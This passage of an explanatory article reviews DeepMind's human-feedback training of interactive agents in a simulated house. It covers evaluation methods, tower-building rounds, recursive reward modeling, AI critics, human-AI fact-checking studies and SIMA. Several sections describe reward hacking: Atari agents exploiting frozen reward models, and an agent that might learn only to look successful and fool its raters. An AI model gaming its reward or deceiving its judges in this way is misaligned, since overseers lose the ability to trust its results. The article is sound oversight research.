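The marks also don't show how important an event is. Placing the duck on the shelf completes the task, but it produces the same kind of label as picking the duck up. Reward sketching treats success separately, with its own band at the top of the curve and its own term in the loss. The IBT model can still learn a larger rise for completing a task, but the marks don't require it to. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a related weakness of methods that compare nearby moments. These methods can miss how an early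 event affects a much later one, and small errors can accumulate when they add up many comparisons.

Imitation partly makes up for this short-sightedness. The recordings show people completing long tasks, and the cloning loss trains the agent to copy each of their actions, even when the benefit comes much later. An agent that has learned from people to clear a space before building may keep doing so, even though the reward model does little to encourage it. But imitation can only preserve plans that people demonstrated often enough for the agent to copy.

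The researchers suggest having people judge longer stretches of interaction. A rater who saw that the finished tower was right could then approve of taking down the blocks. But the agent would get fewer rewards and would again have to work out which of hundreds of actions had earned them.

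## How much did human feedback improve the interactive agents?

In Atari, the researchers could look up the hidden score to see whether an agent had improved. A request such as putting an armchair far from the bed has no equivalent score, so the simulated-house team tested the BC+RL agent on scripted tasks, on a standard set of recorded situations, and in live sessions with people. The agent beat its imitation-only counterpart in all three, but each kind of test can miss something.

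### What each test can miss

Scripted tasks are the easiest tests to run. The six tasks are going somewhere, lifting an object, putting one object next to another, naming a color, counting, and saying whether something exists. A program gives each instruction in fixed wording and checks the outcome against a fixed rule, so the team can repeat the tests throughout training. But the rules are easy to get wrong. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* acknowledges that it is unclear how high an object has to go to count as lifted, especially if the object is a table. The six tasks also leave out most of what people ask for.

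Live sessions come closest to measuring what the team wanted to know. A person acts as setter for five minutes, gives 3.5 instructions on average, and reports whether each interaction succeeded. These sessions are slow and expensive, and the results are noisy because every session is different. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), setters also give weaker agents easier tasks. This makes a weak agent look better than it is and can hide part of an improvement.

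That paper introduced the Standardised Test Suite (STS) as a compromise. Each test, or *scenario*, comes from a recording of a real session:

1. A program recreates the house and replays the recording up to the setter's instruction.
2. The agent takes control of the solver's robot and continues on its own.
3. People later watch a video of the result and judge it a success or a failure.

Every agent faces the same scenarios, and no setter has to be present while it acts. STS scores also followed live judgments more closely than scores on the scripted tasks did (0.81 against 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match).

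To test the 2022 agents, the team randomly chose 162 scenarios from sessions in which setters had tried to give instructions the agent would struggle with. One setter asked for a triangle made of two square objects and a rectangular one, and another asked for two "water swimming objects". Each agent attempted every scenario ten times. A few requests were impossible, such as eating two fruits from the pantry, because the robots can only move, look around, handle objects and type, so even an ideal solver would probably score below 100 percent. The score of human players is a more useful standard, though an agent could exceed it because people make mistakes too.

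The recorded setter can't respond once the agent takes over, so the STS can't show whether an agent that asks a good question would use the answer. The overall score also mostly reflects movement, because only about 40 of the 162 scenarios are questions.

### Results against imitation alone

The clearest comparison comes from the scripted task of putting one object next to another. With behavioral cloning alone, the agent's success rate stopped rising after about 700,000 training updates. From that point, more behavioral cloning didn't help, but adding reinforcement learning on the reward model roughly doubled the success rate. The agent trained with both methods also did better on the other five scripted tasks.

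On the STS, people judged the BC+RL agent successful significantly more often than the imitation agent, and it succeeded faster. The recordings may explain some of the difference in speed. Human players in the house were idle 69 percent of the time on average, and an agent that imitates them learns to pause too. The learned reward counts for less the later it arrives, so the BC+RL agent gains by finishing quickly.

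In live sessions, the BC+RL agent succeeded in 89 percent of interactions. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as 93 percent of the human level in some places and 92 percent in others, possibly because of rounding, and DeepMind used the lower figure in its announcement. Either figure implies that people succeeded about 96 percent of the time. The ratio of success rates makes the agent sound closer to people than it was, because it failed roughly three times as often as they did (11 percent of interactions versus about 4 percent).

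The previous year's imitation agent had succeeded in just over 70 percent of similar sessions. Human feedback accounts for only part of the difference, because the 2022 agents also had a larger network, with 71 million parameters instead of 57 million. The 2022 imitation agent is a fairer comparison, because it had the same design as the BC+RL agent except for the part that predicts future reward. It did significantly worse in live sessions.

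The people who judged these tests probably looked for much the same things as the people whose marks had trained the reward model, so an agent that had only learned to look successful could have fooled both groups. The scripted tasks provide a check on this, because a program measured success on them. The agent's success rate at placing objects doubled, and it had never received the program's results as rewards.

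### Would a bigger network have done as well?

The team also trained an imitation agent with 165 million parameters. The BC+RL agent had less than half as many parameters but beat it on both the scripted tasks and the STS. Learning from the reward model therefore helped more than doubling the size of the network did.

Feedback may not have been the easier way to improve the agent, since the reward model needed five million marks. The larger imitation agent may also have lacked the data to make use of its size. In 2021 the team found that its agents were already memorizing parts of the recordings, and suggested collecting more human play before building larger networks. A fairer comparison would have used an imitation agent trained on as many additional hours of play as people had spent on marking, but the team didn't report one.

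In another experiment, the researchers built agents of four sizes, from 5 million to 165 million parameters. The BC+RL agent beat the imitation agent at every size, and its performance improved with each increase in size. Such steady gains from larger networks have been rare in reinforcement learning. But the researchers enlarged the imitation agent, the reward model and the final agent together, so the results don't show whether the gains came from more capable agents or a better reward model.

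### Smaller gains in answering questions

Feedback improved the agents' movement significantly more than their speech, probably for two reasons. The training gave the reward less influence over what the agent said than over how it moved, and a reward is less informative about answers than about movement. If the agent says there are three candles and receives a negative reward, it doesn't learn whether there were two or four, whereas a recording of a person answering the same question contains the right number. By contrast, an agent that moves toward the wrong object can turn around, and the reward can guide it through each stage of the task.

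Answers in the recordings also averaged only about two words, so the agent had little to gain from better phrasing. To answer correctly, it mainly had to find and recognize the right objects. The researchers suggest borrowing methods from chat systems trained on human feedback, but they don't report which of these causes mattered.

### When the tests disagree

For comparison, the team trained another agent by reinforcement learning on the six scripted tasks, using the program's verdicts as rewards. It did well on those tasks but poorly on the STS. The paper describes this agent as struggling when interacting with humans, but the evidence comes from people's verdicts on recorded scenarios, not from live sessions.

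A team that relied on the scripted tasks would have thought this agent very good. Scores on those tasks are a reasonable check on agents that never train on them, but they mean much less for an agent that does. The researchers presume that the agent couldn't cope with the variety of human requests. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate two possible causes. The agent learned from rigid rules for success, and it practiced only six kinds of instruction, while the BC+RL agent practiced on thousands of instructions that people had made up. Even with perfect rules, practice on six tasks might not have prepared an agent to build a triangle out of books.

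The choice of test also mattered for the agents that practiced with artificial setters, because their weakness appeared only in the difficult STS scenarios. Live setters may not have made enough difficult requests to reveal it. The reported 89 percent success rate therefore applies to ordinary requests from cooperative people, and the agent would probably do worse with someone trying to find its limits.

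DeepMind later automated both the setter and the judge. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for virtual worlds that practices on tasks set and scored by Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. Gemini can use the results to focus new tasks on skills the agent lacks, which could help with the problem of setters choosing tasks that are too easy.

### Two rounds of building towers

The main agent went through the cycle of marking, reward modeling and reinforcement learning only once. To test whether repeating the cycle would help, the team chose a single kind of task, building a tower. Setters could still vary the request widely, for example by asking for particular objects or a particular place.

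In the first round, people gave such instructions to the imitation agent in 55,000 episodes. Raters marked the episodes, a reward model learned from the marks, and a new agent trained on the reward model. In the second round, people gave instructions to this new agent in another 66,000 episodes. The team added these to the first set and trained another reward model and another agent, both starting again from the imitation agent's weights. People then judged all the agents on an STS made up of tower-building scenarios. DeepMind published the success rates:

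| Solver | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 28% |
| BC+RL agent, first round | 57% |
| People | 61% |
| BC+RL agent, second round | 72% |

The first round doubled the success rate, and the second raised it above the human level. This is the paper's best evidence that human feedback can make an agent better than the people it imitated. In the earlier Atari experiments, agents outscored their demonstrator in Pong and Enduro, but the demonstrator was not good at either game.

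The human success rate was not very high here either. People failed at almost four towers in ten, perhaps because the requests were awkward or because stacking objects with a mouse and keyboard is difficult. The agent did better than the average player at this task, but not necessarily better than a skilled one.

It is also unclear why the second round helped. Its reward model learned from 121,000 episodes, more than twice as many as the first, and the new episodes came from a more capable agent. To separate the two effects, the team could have collected the second 66,000 episodes from the old imitation agent as well. If that had produced a similar gain, the amount of feedback would have mattered more than which agent was being judged.

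Two rounds are too few to tell how much more the agents would improve. The gain fell from 29 percentage points in the first round to 15 in the second, which may be the start of a plateau. The feedback also took a lot of time. At five minutes per episode, people spent about 10,000 hours giving instructions for this one kind of task, not counting the time needed to mark the recordings. In discussing the smaller gains in speech, the paper mentions preliminary work on naming objects, a question-answering task, but gives no results for it.

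### Why did a fixed reward model work this time?

The main BC+RL agent trained on a reward model that received no new human feedback during the agent's training. When Ibarz and colleagues froze their reward models in Atari, agents learned to exploit them in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and their true scores collapsed. But in the simulated house, people's judgments of the interactive agent improved.

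The contrast is less stark than this suggests, because the frozen models caused no such collapse in the other six Atari games. The evidence from the house is also less detailed. The average learned reward rose steadily throughout training and was about as high on held-out episodes as on training episodes. This shows that the agent hadn't just memorized episodes, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking, because the same reward model scored both sets and the learned reward had also risen in the three Atari failures. The evidence against serious exploitation comes from the human judgments and the scripted tasks, which could still have missed rare exploits.

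The interactive-agents team considered its reward models useful only for behavior close to the current policy, and expected people to provide more feedback as training proceeded. Christiano and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from Pong. The large improvement from a single round of feedback therefore needs an explanation.

The BC+RL agent began as a copy of the imitation agent, and many of the marked episodes showed imitation agents, so the reward model was probably accurate for the behavior it first had to score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why this accuracy can fade as the agent changes. If the network can't represent people's judgments exactly, training finds the best approximation for the behavior in the data, and a different approximation may be best for the agent's new behavior. Even unlimited labels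 on the old behavior wouldn't solve this. An agent that starts out competent has less need to change, so this problem should affect it less.

But the Atari agents also started from demonstrations. Imitation gave them a poor start in Montezuma's Revenge, but in Private Eye it worked about as well as training on the true score. Training with the frozen reward model still failed in Private Eye, so a competent start can't be enough by itself.

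Both the BC+RL agent and the Atari agents kept imitating people during reinforcement learning, but the Atari agents had far less to copy. The recordings for Private Eye last 12 minutes, and an agent that leaves the expert's route soon reaches situations the recordings don't cover. The BC+RL agent's house recordings contain nearly three years of play in randomly arranged rooms, so imitation could keep its behavior close to people's almost anywhere it went.

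Experiments on language models suggest how such a restraint might work. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) penalized a model for moving away from its starting point, which had much the same effect as stopping the training early. At any distance from the start, the model's true score was about the same with the penalty as without it, though the researchers caution that this result may depend on the training settings. If imitation worked like this in the house, it protected the agent by limiting how much the agent changed, and a longer or more aggressive training run might still have ended badly. But imitation also teaches an agent useful behavior, which a penalty on distance doesn't do.

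The interactive-agents team had more data, with about 5.1 million human feedback marks compared with at most 6,800 labels in an Atari run. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models, more comparisons reduced overoptimization, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. That threshold may not apply to Atari, but informative labels were scarce in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

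However, the benefit of extra data may grow slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much a policy can gain from comparisons in a simplified setting:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of the possible answers, K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a request. The smaller of the two terms in braces sets the limit. With few comparisons, moving further from the starting policy soon stops helping and risks overoptimization. Collecting many comparisons lets the policy usefully move further.

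If p is 1, the logarithm is about 9.5 for 6,800 comparisons and 16.1 for 5.1 million. Having 750 times as much data would raise the useful distance by 70 percent and the possible gain by only 30 percent. In the house, p would be lower than in a single Atari game, because a mark about building a tower gives little information about how to count candles, and this would shrink the advantage further. The formula is only a rough guide to either experiment, because it treats the agent as choosing one answer from many independent ones, and marks aren't the same as comparisons of separate answers. But the pattern it predicts fit tests on language models with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. The formula suggests that the amount of data alone is unlikely to explain why the house agent did so much better with a fixed reward model.

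The range of tasks in the data may matter more. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained detectors to judge whether tasks in the same house had succeeded, using people's verdicts on 546,887 episodes. On kinds of tasks missing from the training data, a network designed for the purpose was right 49.9 percent of the time, about the same as guessing (50 percent). A detector based on Flamingo, a large model already trained on images and text, was right 59.3 percent of the time. The BC+RL agent's reward model seldom had to evaluate unfamiliar kinds of tasks, because the agent practiced on instructions replayed from recordings much like those that people had marked.

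The episodes with swapped instructions or remarks served as artificial wrong examples. They closed an obvious loophole, in which an agent earns reward for competently doing something nobody asked for. The Atari reward models had no equivalent. Their automatic labels compared the expert only with a beginner, which taught them little about the strange behavior of an agent that had learned to exploit them. Swapping instructions wouldn't prevent every exploit, such as picking up the right duck again and again, though rewarding only the change in utility may have helped with that.

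The paper doesn't test these explanations against each other. The team could have trained the agent without the imitation losses, or with a reward model trained on only a small fraction of the marks or no artificial examples, and checked whether human judgments fell while the learned reward kept rising. The tower experiment comes closest to testing the effect of new feedback. Each agent trained on a fixed reward model, and the first improved greatly without any new marks during training. The second still did better after people had marked the first agent's play, so further feedback can help a good deal even when a fixed reward model is good enough to learn from.

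## Did the experiments include tasks that people cannot judge unaided?

The raters who marked the tower-building episodes could see whether the tower was standing. In the 2018 agenda, Leike and colleagues also discuss tasks that people may be unable to judge by watching. They say a result may be too technical, like machine code, or too complex, like a company's computer network, or its effects may come late, as when someone releases a new gene into an ecosystem. For such tasks they propose recursive reward modeling, in which agents that people have already trained help them judge the next agent. None of the experiments from 2017 to 2022 used this method.

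### Help from earlier agents

The procedure starts with ordinary reward modeling, in which a person judges agent A₁ unaided. Each agent Aₖ₋₁ then helps the person judge the next agent, Aₖ. The helper might summarize a large amount of data, look up background information, solve part of the problem or explain how the new agent works internally. The person still makes the judgment that trains the reward model.

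Leike and colleagues use the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging its work unaided means reading a whole novel every time. Helper agents could summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do these tasks, and the results are short, so people can train the helpers with ordinary reward modeling.

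The helpers have to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the plot is consistent, the agent may learn to write polished chapters that don't fit together. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the judging and another could look for aspects the first had left out.

They also compare the scheme with statements in logic. Ordinary reward modeling is like solving

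∃x φ(x)

which means "there is an x for which φ(x) is true". The agent proposes a behavior x, and the person checks it. With one helper, the problem becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

or "there is an x for which φ(x, y) is true whatever y is". In chess, x could be a move that keeps the advantage against every reply y. A₂ proposes the move, A₁ looks for the reply that refutes it, and the person judges only the position after both moves. Each further helper adds another layer, so people could in principle judge answers to much harder questions than they could check alone. But the comparison assumes that A₁ finds the refutation if there is one. If A₁ misses it, the person approves a bad move and A₂ learns to play it.

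Leike and colleagues leave open whether such errors accumulate. Suppose that 2 percent of the judgments that train A₁ are wrong. In each later round, people misjudge 2 percent of cases on their own, and the helper's flaws add b times the previous round's error rate. If b is 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 4 percent. If b is 1.5, it reaches about 26 percent in the fifth round. Using several helpers, or training agents to look for mistakes, might keep b low. The agenda does not estimate b, and the later experiments could not provide an estimate.

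### What the judges could see

An ordinary person could judge the agents by watching a clip or an episode, whether they played Atari, moved objects with a robot arm or followed instructions in the simulated house. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends learned rewards for cases where people can judge "naturally, intuitively, and quickly". This excludes the tasks that recursive reward modeling is meant for, which people cannot judge unaided.

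A few parts of the experiments resemble recursion, but in none of them did a trained model help people judge an agent. In the tower experiment, people judged a first agent and then trained a second one, but the first agent didn't help anyone judge the second. In some house episodes, a person took over from a failing agent, so the person helped the agent. The Playroom team trained a network to predict raters' verdicts, but used it to replace raters rather than help them.

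### Is judging easier than doing?

The experiments provide more evidence about the assumption behind recursion, that judging a result is often easier than producing it. The backflip and driving level with other cars in Enduro support this assumption, since people taught both just by comparing clips, and both are easier to recognize than to perform. The towers also support it, because the agent trained on people's marks built them more reliably than people did.

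Judging was harder in Q\*bert, where human labels failed in 2017, possibly because the 1.7-second clips were confusing. A whole game of Q\*bert is probably no harder to judge than a game of Pong.

Short clips may also explain why labelers' attempts to encourage exploration backfired in 2018. Labelers are supposed to judge only outcomes, but many short clips don't show one, so they have to guess where the behavior is leading. That requires some of the knowledge needed to play well.

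So judging a task was easier than doing it when the judge could see the result, but this was much less reliably true when the judge saw only a fragment. A helper might have supplied the missing context, for example by telling the Q\*bert labeler which blocks had just changed color. Nobody tried this in Atari, and the first substantial tests of such help used language models.

### Critics that find flaws

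Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, cite recursive reward modeling as one of the ideas behind their work at OpenAI. They trained a language model to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. They then asked people to find as many flaws as possible in summaries of texts up to about 3,000 words long. Half the time, people saw eight criticisms written by the model, which they could adopt or edit.

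With this help, people found about 50 percent more flaws and took little extra time. They found something to criticize in 78 percent of the model's own summaries, compared with 54 percent without help. But people might have accepted bad criticisms, so the researchers also had some writers plant a hard-to-spot flaw in a summary. Assisted readers found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for unassisted readers.

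The people who wrote these misleading summaries judged 71 percent of the criticisms made with help to be valid, compared with 73 percent of those made without it. Since there were more criticisms with help, the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. A reward model trained on such judgments would learn from both valid and invalid criticisms.

In the same experiment, the model often detected that a summary was flawed but could not write a criticism that explained the flaw to a person. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but the gap between what they could detect and what they could explain did not clearly narrow.

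OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, was closer to the 2018 recipe because it was trained with a reward model. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then rank criticisms of that code. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which they then used to train CriticGPT. CriticGPT is an A₁ in the agenda's terms because people judged its criticisms directly, with a known bug to check them against, and it then helped people judge another model's work.

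On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63 percent of cases. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer imaginary bugs because people often deleted its comments.

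CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people rechecked "flawless" answers without help, they gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24 percent excludes answers in which it found no problem. It still shows that unaided raters let many flawed answers into the training process.

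McAleese and colleagues did not train a new coding model on judgments made with the critic's help, because comparing models trained with and without the critic would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that a critic could consistently bias the labels. They described criticism as only the first step of recursive reward modeling.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment

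People can also rely too much on a helper. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this by having people check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. They also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

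The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people and 80.6 percent for several people voting together. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it got 60.5 percent right, while people voting together got 71.3 percent. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. Only one, search results with selected quotations and no AI reasoning or verdict, significantly improved people's accuracy overall. When the AI's hidden verdict was correct, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent unaided. When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as unaided people (64.0 and 61.5 percent). Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made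 people significantly less accurate than unaided judges when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a debate, made no clear difference either way.

Overall accuracy rose from 89.3 to 91.3 percent when people saw evidence for the uncertain sentences and several of them voted on each. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and seeing the evidence no longer made them significantly more accurate. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together now lowered their accuracy. Dividing the sentences between people and the AI still worked, reaching 90.3 percent accuracy without any assistance.

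### Broader tests in 2026

Later results are less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions about general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. On questions where the AI had low confidence, showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. But the AI alone scored 37.7 percent on them, and people improved mainly by adopting its correct suggestions, not by catching its mistakes.

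*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 3,957 items and 416 raters. The tasks included spotting deception by an AI model and recognizing unsafe plans. Three people judged each item, and the researchers used the most common answer. Some raters saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short reason. Others worked through the item in smaller steps, most of which Gemini had already filled in.

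| Items | Unaided | Three answers from Sonnet | Smaller steps from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because gains on some items offset losses on others. On items that the models got right, people did 7.3 points better with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points better with Gemini's. On items that the models got wrong, they did about 15 points worse. Human oversight matters most on these items, because nothing else in the system would catch the error. In recursive reward modeling, the next agent would be trained on the mistakes people adopt from the helper.

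Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. On one set of factual questions, however, Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, perhaps partly because the assistant could not search the web. The researchers caution that comparing the conditions doesn't establish that the assistance caused the differences.

People could still contribute, since always choosing correctly between the unaided group and Sonnet would have given 78.0 percent accuracy, compared with 65.3 percent for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 setups for deciding whose answer to use, mostly based on confidence. Even with the best decision rule for each setup, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than using whichever source was better overall. Google DeepMind's success with the same basic idea may therefore depend on a task where the AI's confidence is unusually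 informative.

The OpenAI results may be consistent with these. A critic points to a flaw that the person can check, and adopting its suggestions makes the person stricter, whereas an assistant that proposes answers can lead the person to abandon a correct one. Google DeepMind's evidence-only condition fits this pattern because it gave people something to check without a verdict to copy. But no experiment compared criticisms, evidence and proposed answers on the same tasks.

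All these studies also needed correct answers to measure against, so they used planted flaws, answer keys or careful human labels. Someone could therefore judge the tasks, even if the raters often could not. The studies measured only the quality of the judgments, and none trained the next agent on assisted judgments to see whether the helper's errors grew or shrank.

### Who judges DeepMind's later agents?

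*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes SIMA, DeepMind's next agent for simulated worlds, which follows instructions in commercial video games and in research environments, including the Playhouse. SIMA did not use the 2022 reward model. It learned by behavioral cloning from human play, with an extra task of predicting when a goal was complete. Most instructions took less than about ten seconds to carry out. People who had played a game for at least 16 hours judged videos of the agent, but only to evaluate it.

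Its successor, *SIMA 2* (2025), starts from a version of Gemini. It also learns from human play, along with a smaller set of examples to which Gemini has added reasoning and dialogue. It then trains by reinforcement learning. People proposed many of the tasks, but the reward for each task comes from a programmed function that checks whether the agent has succeeded.

This is surprising because in 2022 an agent trained on programmed rewards for six scripted tasks did poorly on people's requests. SIMA 2 was trained on a much wider range of tasks and started with Gemini's knowledge of language. It succeeded about twice as often as SIMA, both on tasks that people judged and on automatic tests. The comparison doesn't show how much the programmed rewards contributed, because the underlying model and the training data changed too.

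In SIMA 2's self-improvement experiments, Gemini replaced human raters, setting the tasks and scoring the results. It watched a video of each attempt and gave the attempt 0 to 100 points for completing the task without unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success. People had a small part in the scoring, as the researchers adjusted Gemini's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of paired videos.

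In ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on, the agent at first completed less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 points on every task, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. However, the same Gemini model provided both the rewards and these final scores, so the rise could partly reflect behavior that the model scores too highly. Hidden game scores revealed this problem in the Atari experiments.

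The researchers also had a person guide the agent through the game's early stages. After practicing on tasks that Gemini set and scored, the agent built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. This is better evidence of real improvement than Gemini's rating of a video, because it depends on what the agent achieved in the game.

In SIMA 2, Gemini replaces the human rater instead of helping a person judge, so this is not recursive reward modeling. Someone watching the videos could tell whether the agent had put out a campfire or found the rain collector. Automating these judgments saves a great deal of human time, but it doesn't extend what people can judge.
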